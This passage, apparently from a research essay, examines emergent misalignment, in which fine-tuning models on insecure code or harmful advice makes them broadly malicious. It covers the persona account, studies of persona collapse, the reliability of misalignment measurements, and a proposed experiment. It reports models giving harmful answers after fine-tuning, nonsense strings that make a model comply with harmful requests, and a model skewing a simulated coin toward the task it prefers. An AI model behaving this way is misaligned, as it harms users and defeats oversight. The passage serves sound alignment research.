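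It is weaker evidence against personas in general. The average of -0.082 is small because large correlations in opposite directions offset each other, and for Olmo the instruction produced almost exactly the same decline as fine-tuning. A model that has only received an instruction has never trained on insecure code, so there is no particular reason for its behavior to depend on distance from that data. A persona also need not be equally active on every prompt. Dubiński and colleagues describe "conditional personas", which appear only when a prompt contains certain cues. If each prompt is evidence about which character is speaking, a prompt that resembles the training data should bring out the bad character more strongly, and harm should fall with distance.

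The weakness of this defence is that an account that allows any persona to depend on any cue can fit almost every pattern of spread. Some of Li and colleagues' other results are still hard to explain this way. Misalignment halved when they rewrote the same data as code, although a reader would infer much the same character from bad medical advice in either form. Random tokens at the end of a question also changed the harm in the answers a great deal. Marks and colleagues discuss a related case, in which strings of nonsense make a model comply with harmful requests. They attribute it to faults in the underlying network that spoil its portrayal of the Assistant, and liken this to getting an author drunk. If they are right, the character alone does not determine the model's conduct.

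Training a preference into the Assistant can also affect text the model writes for other characters. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user and had it continue the message rather than answer it. The user would assign it a harmless problem about dice if a coin landed heads and a plan to poison a city's water if it landed tails. The model made the coin land heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred as the Assistant, while the same model before its later training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

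### Damage to the characters themselves

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, in addition to any shift towards a bad character. They had four models each play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora. In each role, the models answered 30 questions about morality ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5.

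The answers became more extreme after training on insecure code. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers also became less stable. The same character's answers to the same question differed by four points or more in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, in two cases after secure code and in none before fine-tuning. The models had not simply become less able, since none showed a clear loss on a general knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes when it had to look up numbers in a table and reply in the same short format.

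Inside one Qwen model, Costa and Vicente recorded the activity for 1,000 characters and calculated how many directions it effectively varied along:

effective directions = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ².

Here λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i. The number is 10 when variation is spread equally over ten directions and 1 when it all lies along one. Moving every character towards evil by the same amount would leave it unchanged. In the last layer, it fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points beyond the change after training on secure code. But averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was only about half a percentage point.

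Secure code also caused much of the damage. Across the four models, the measured stability of the answers fell by 75% after insecure code and by 60% after secure code. The content of the answers may be a more serious problem for the persona account. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to questions about care and fairness. Most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, gave high ratings to nearly everything. None of the villains the researchers tested answered like that, though a deceitful villain might also claim to care. Costa and Vicente accept that both processes could occur together, and suggest adding a training penalty to preserve the original role-play answers. If the Assistant still turned bad under that penalty while the other characters stayed intact, a shift between characters would not require damage to them.

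### How much evidence a human description needs

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often describe models in terms of human motives when their evidence shows only what the models do. The paper distinguishes three kinds of claim. A behavioural claim is that a model gives certain outputs at a certain rate in a certain setting. A functional claim is that these outputs have harmful effects, and a causal claim is that a particular internal process or feature of the training produces the outputs. The claim that a model has adopted a malicious persona is causal, so researchers cannot establish it by counting bad answers. They have to intervene and rule out simpler explanations.

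Even the measured rates of misalignment can be unreliable. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judge models and slightly different cut-off rules, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. Of its coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes and 4.52% after training on scatological themes. Unpopular tastes are poor evidence of malice, so part of what researchers attribute to an evil character may be an effect of any unusual training. Someone defending the character explanation could reply that a person who professes such tastes is probably joking or trying to annoy, but that reply is easier to give after seeing the result.

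OpenAI's experiments with the misaligned persona feature partly meet this standard, because the researchers changed the feature and observed the effect. The feature's name has weaker support, because it is based on reading the passages that activate the feature most. Gupta and colleagues found that detectors built to recognize deception in a model's activity often also fired when the model was being openly sarcastic or reciting a line from a play. Similarly, a feature that responds to quotations from villains might represent a hostile tone rather than a character with aims. Gupta and colleagues think researchers can keep using human terms if they define them and match their claims to the evidence.

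### A reply and a sharper test

Commenting on *the persona selection model*, the LessWrong forum version of Anthropic's essay, a critic argued that the account could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are poorly trained, not malicious, so if the fine-tuned models had stayed friendly, supporters of the account could have said that the Assistant had become a well-meaning beginner.

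One of the essay's authors replied that only the change from the original model matters. In the table of three characters, the beginner is more than three times as likely as the saboteur after one insecure program, but the saboteur's weight has still risen from 0.1% to 6.5%, so malicious answers should become more common. The author added that the training code does not look like ordinary carelessness, because about a sixth of the examples insert an unrequested command that opens a file to every user of the computer. The critic answered that hurried programmers do this all the time, but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. Old bird names are unlikely to be better evidence of a modern speaker than of a 19th-century one.

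The bird names and the Terminator are the best evidence for the persona account, because the direction of the spread follows from facts about the character and would be hard to derive from either similarity or a good-or-bad factor. The critic is partly right about insecure code, since the reply justifies the direction of the effect but not its size, and experts who did not know the result failed to predict it. The account needs someone to record, before training, a prediction that rival accounts do not make.

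Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, came close to such a test. They fine-tuned two open models on answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance, using either answers written by a model playing an evil character or answers that were merely incorrect. The evil answers caused much more misalignment than the incorrect ones, which caused almost none. Only the incorrect answers lowered scores on a general knowledge test. But the evil answers were more openly harmful as well as more revealing of character. The researchers also counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical, which would exclude most honest mistakes.

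A sharper experiment would use one set of medical questions and give each question two wrong answers that are equally dangerous to follow, equally long and equally improbable under the original model. One answer would read like the mistake of a kind but ill-informed person, and the other like the work of someone who knows the truth and wants to do harm. Before training, volunteers would rate the character of whoever wrote each answer. The researchers would then fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each set of answers and test both copies on topics far from medicine, with judges scoring false beliefs and ill will separately.

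The two copies would train on identical questions, so distance between prompts gives no reason to expect them to differ. On the persona account, the first copy should become mistaken but well-meaning on other topics, and the second malicious. If damage to the characters drives the spread, it should be wider in the copy that has lost more of its ability to play different roles, which Costa and Vicente's questionnaire could measure. The wording of the malicious answers might affect the results by itself, so several people would need to write each set of answers in different styles. If the volunteers' ratings predicted the kind of spread better than the other measures did, developers could check a new dataset by asking people what they would think of its author.
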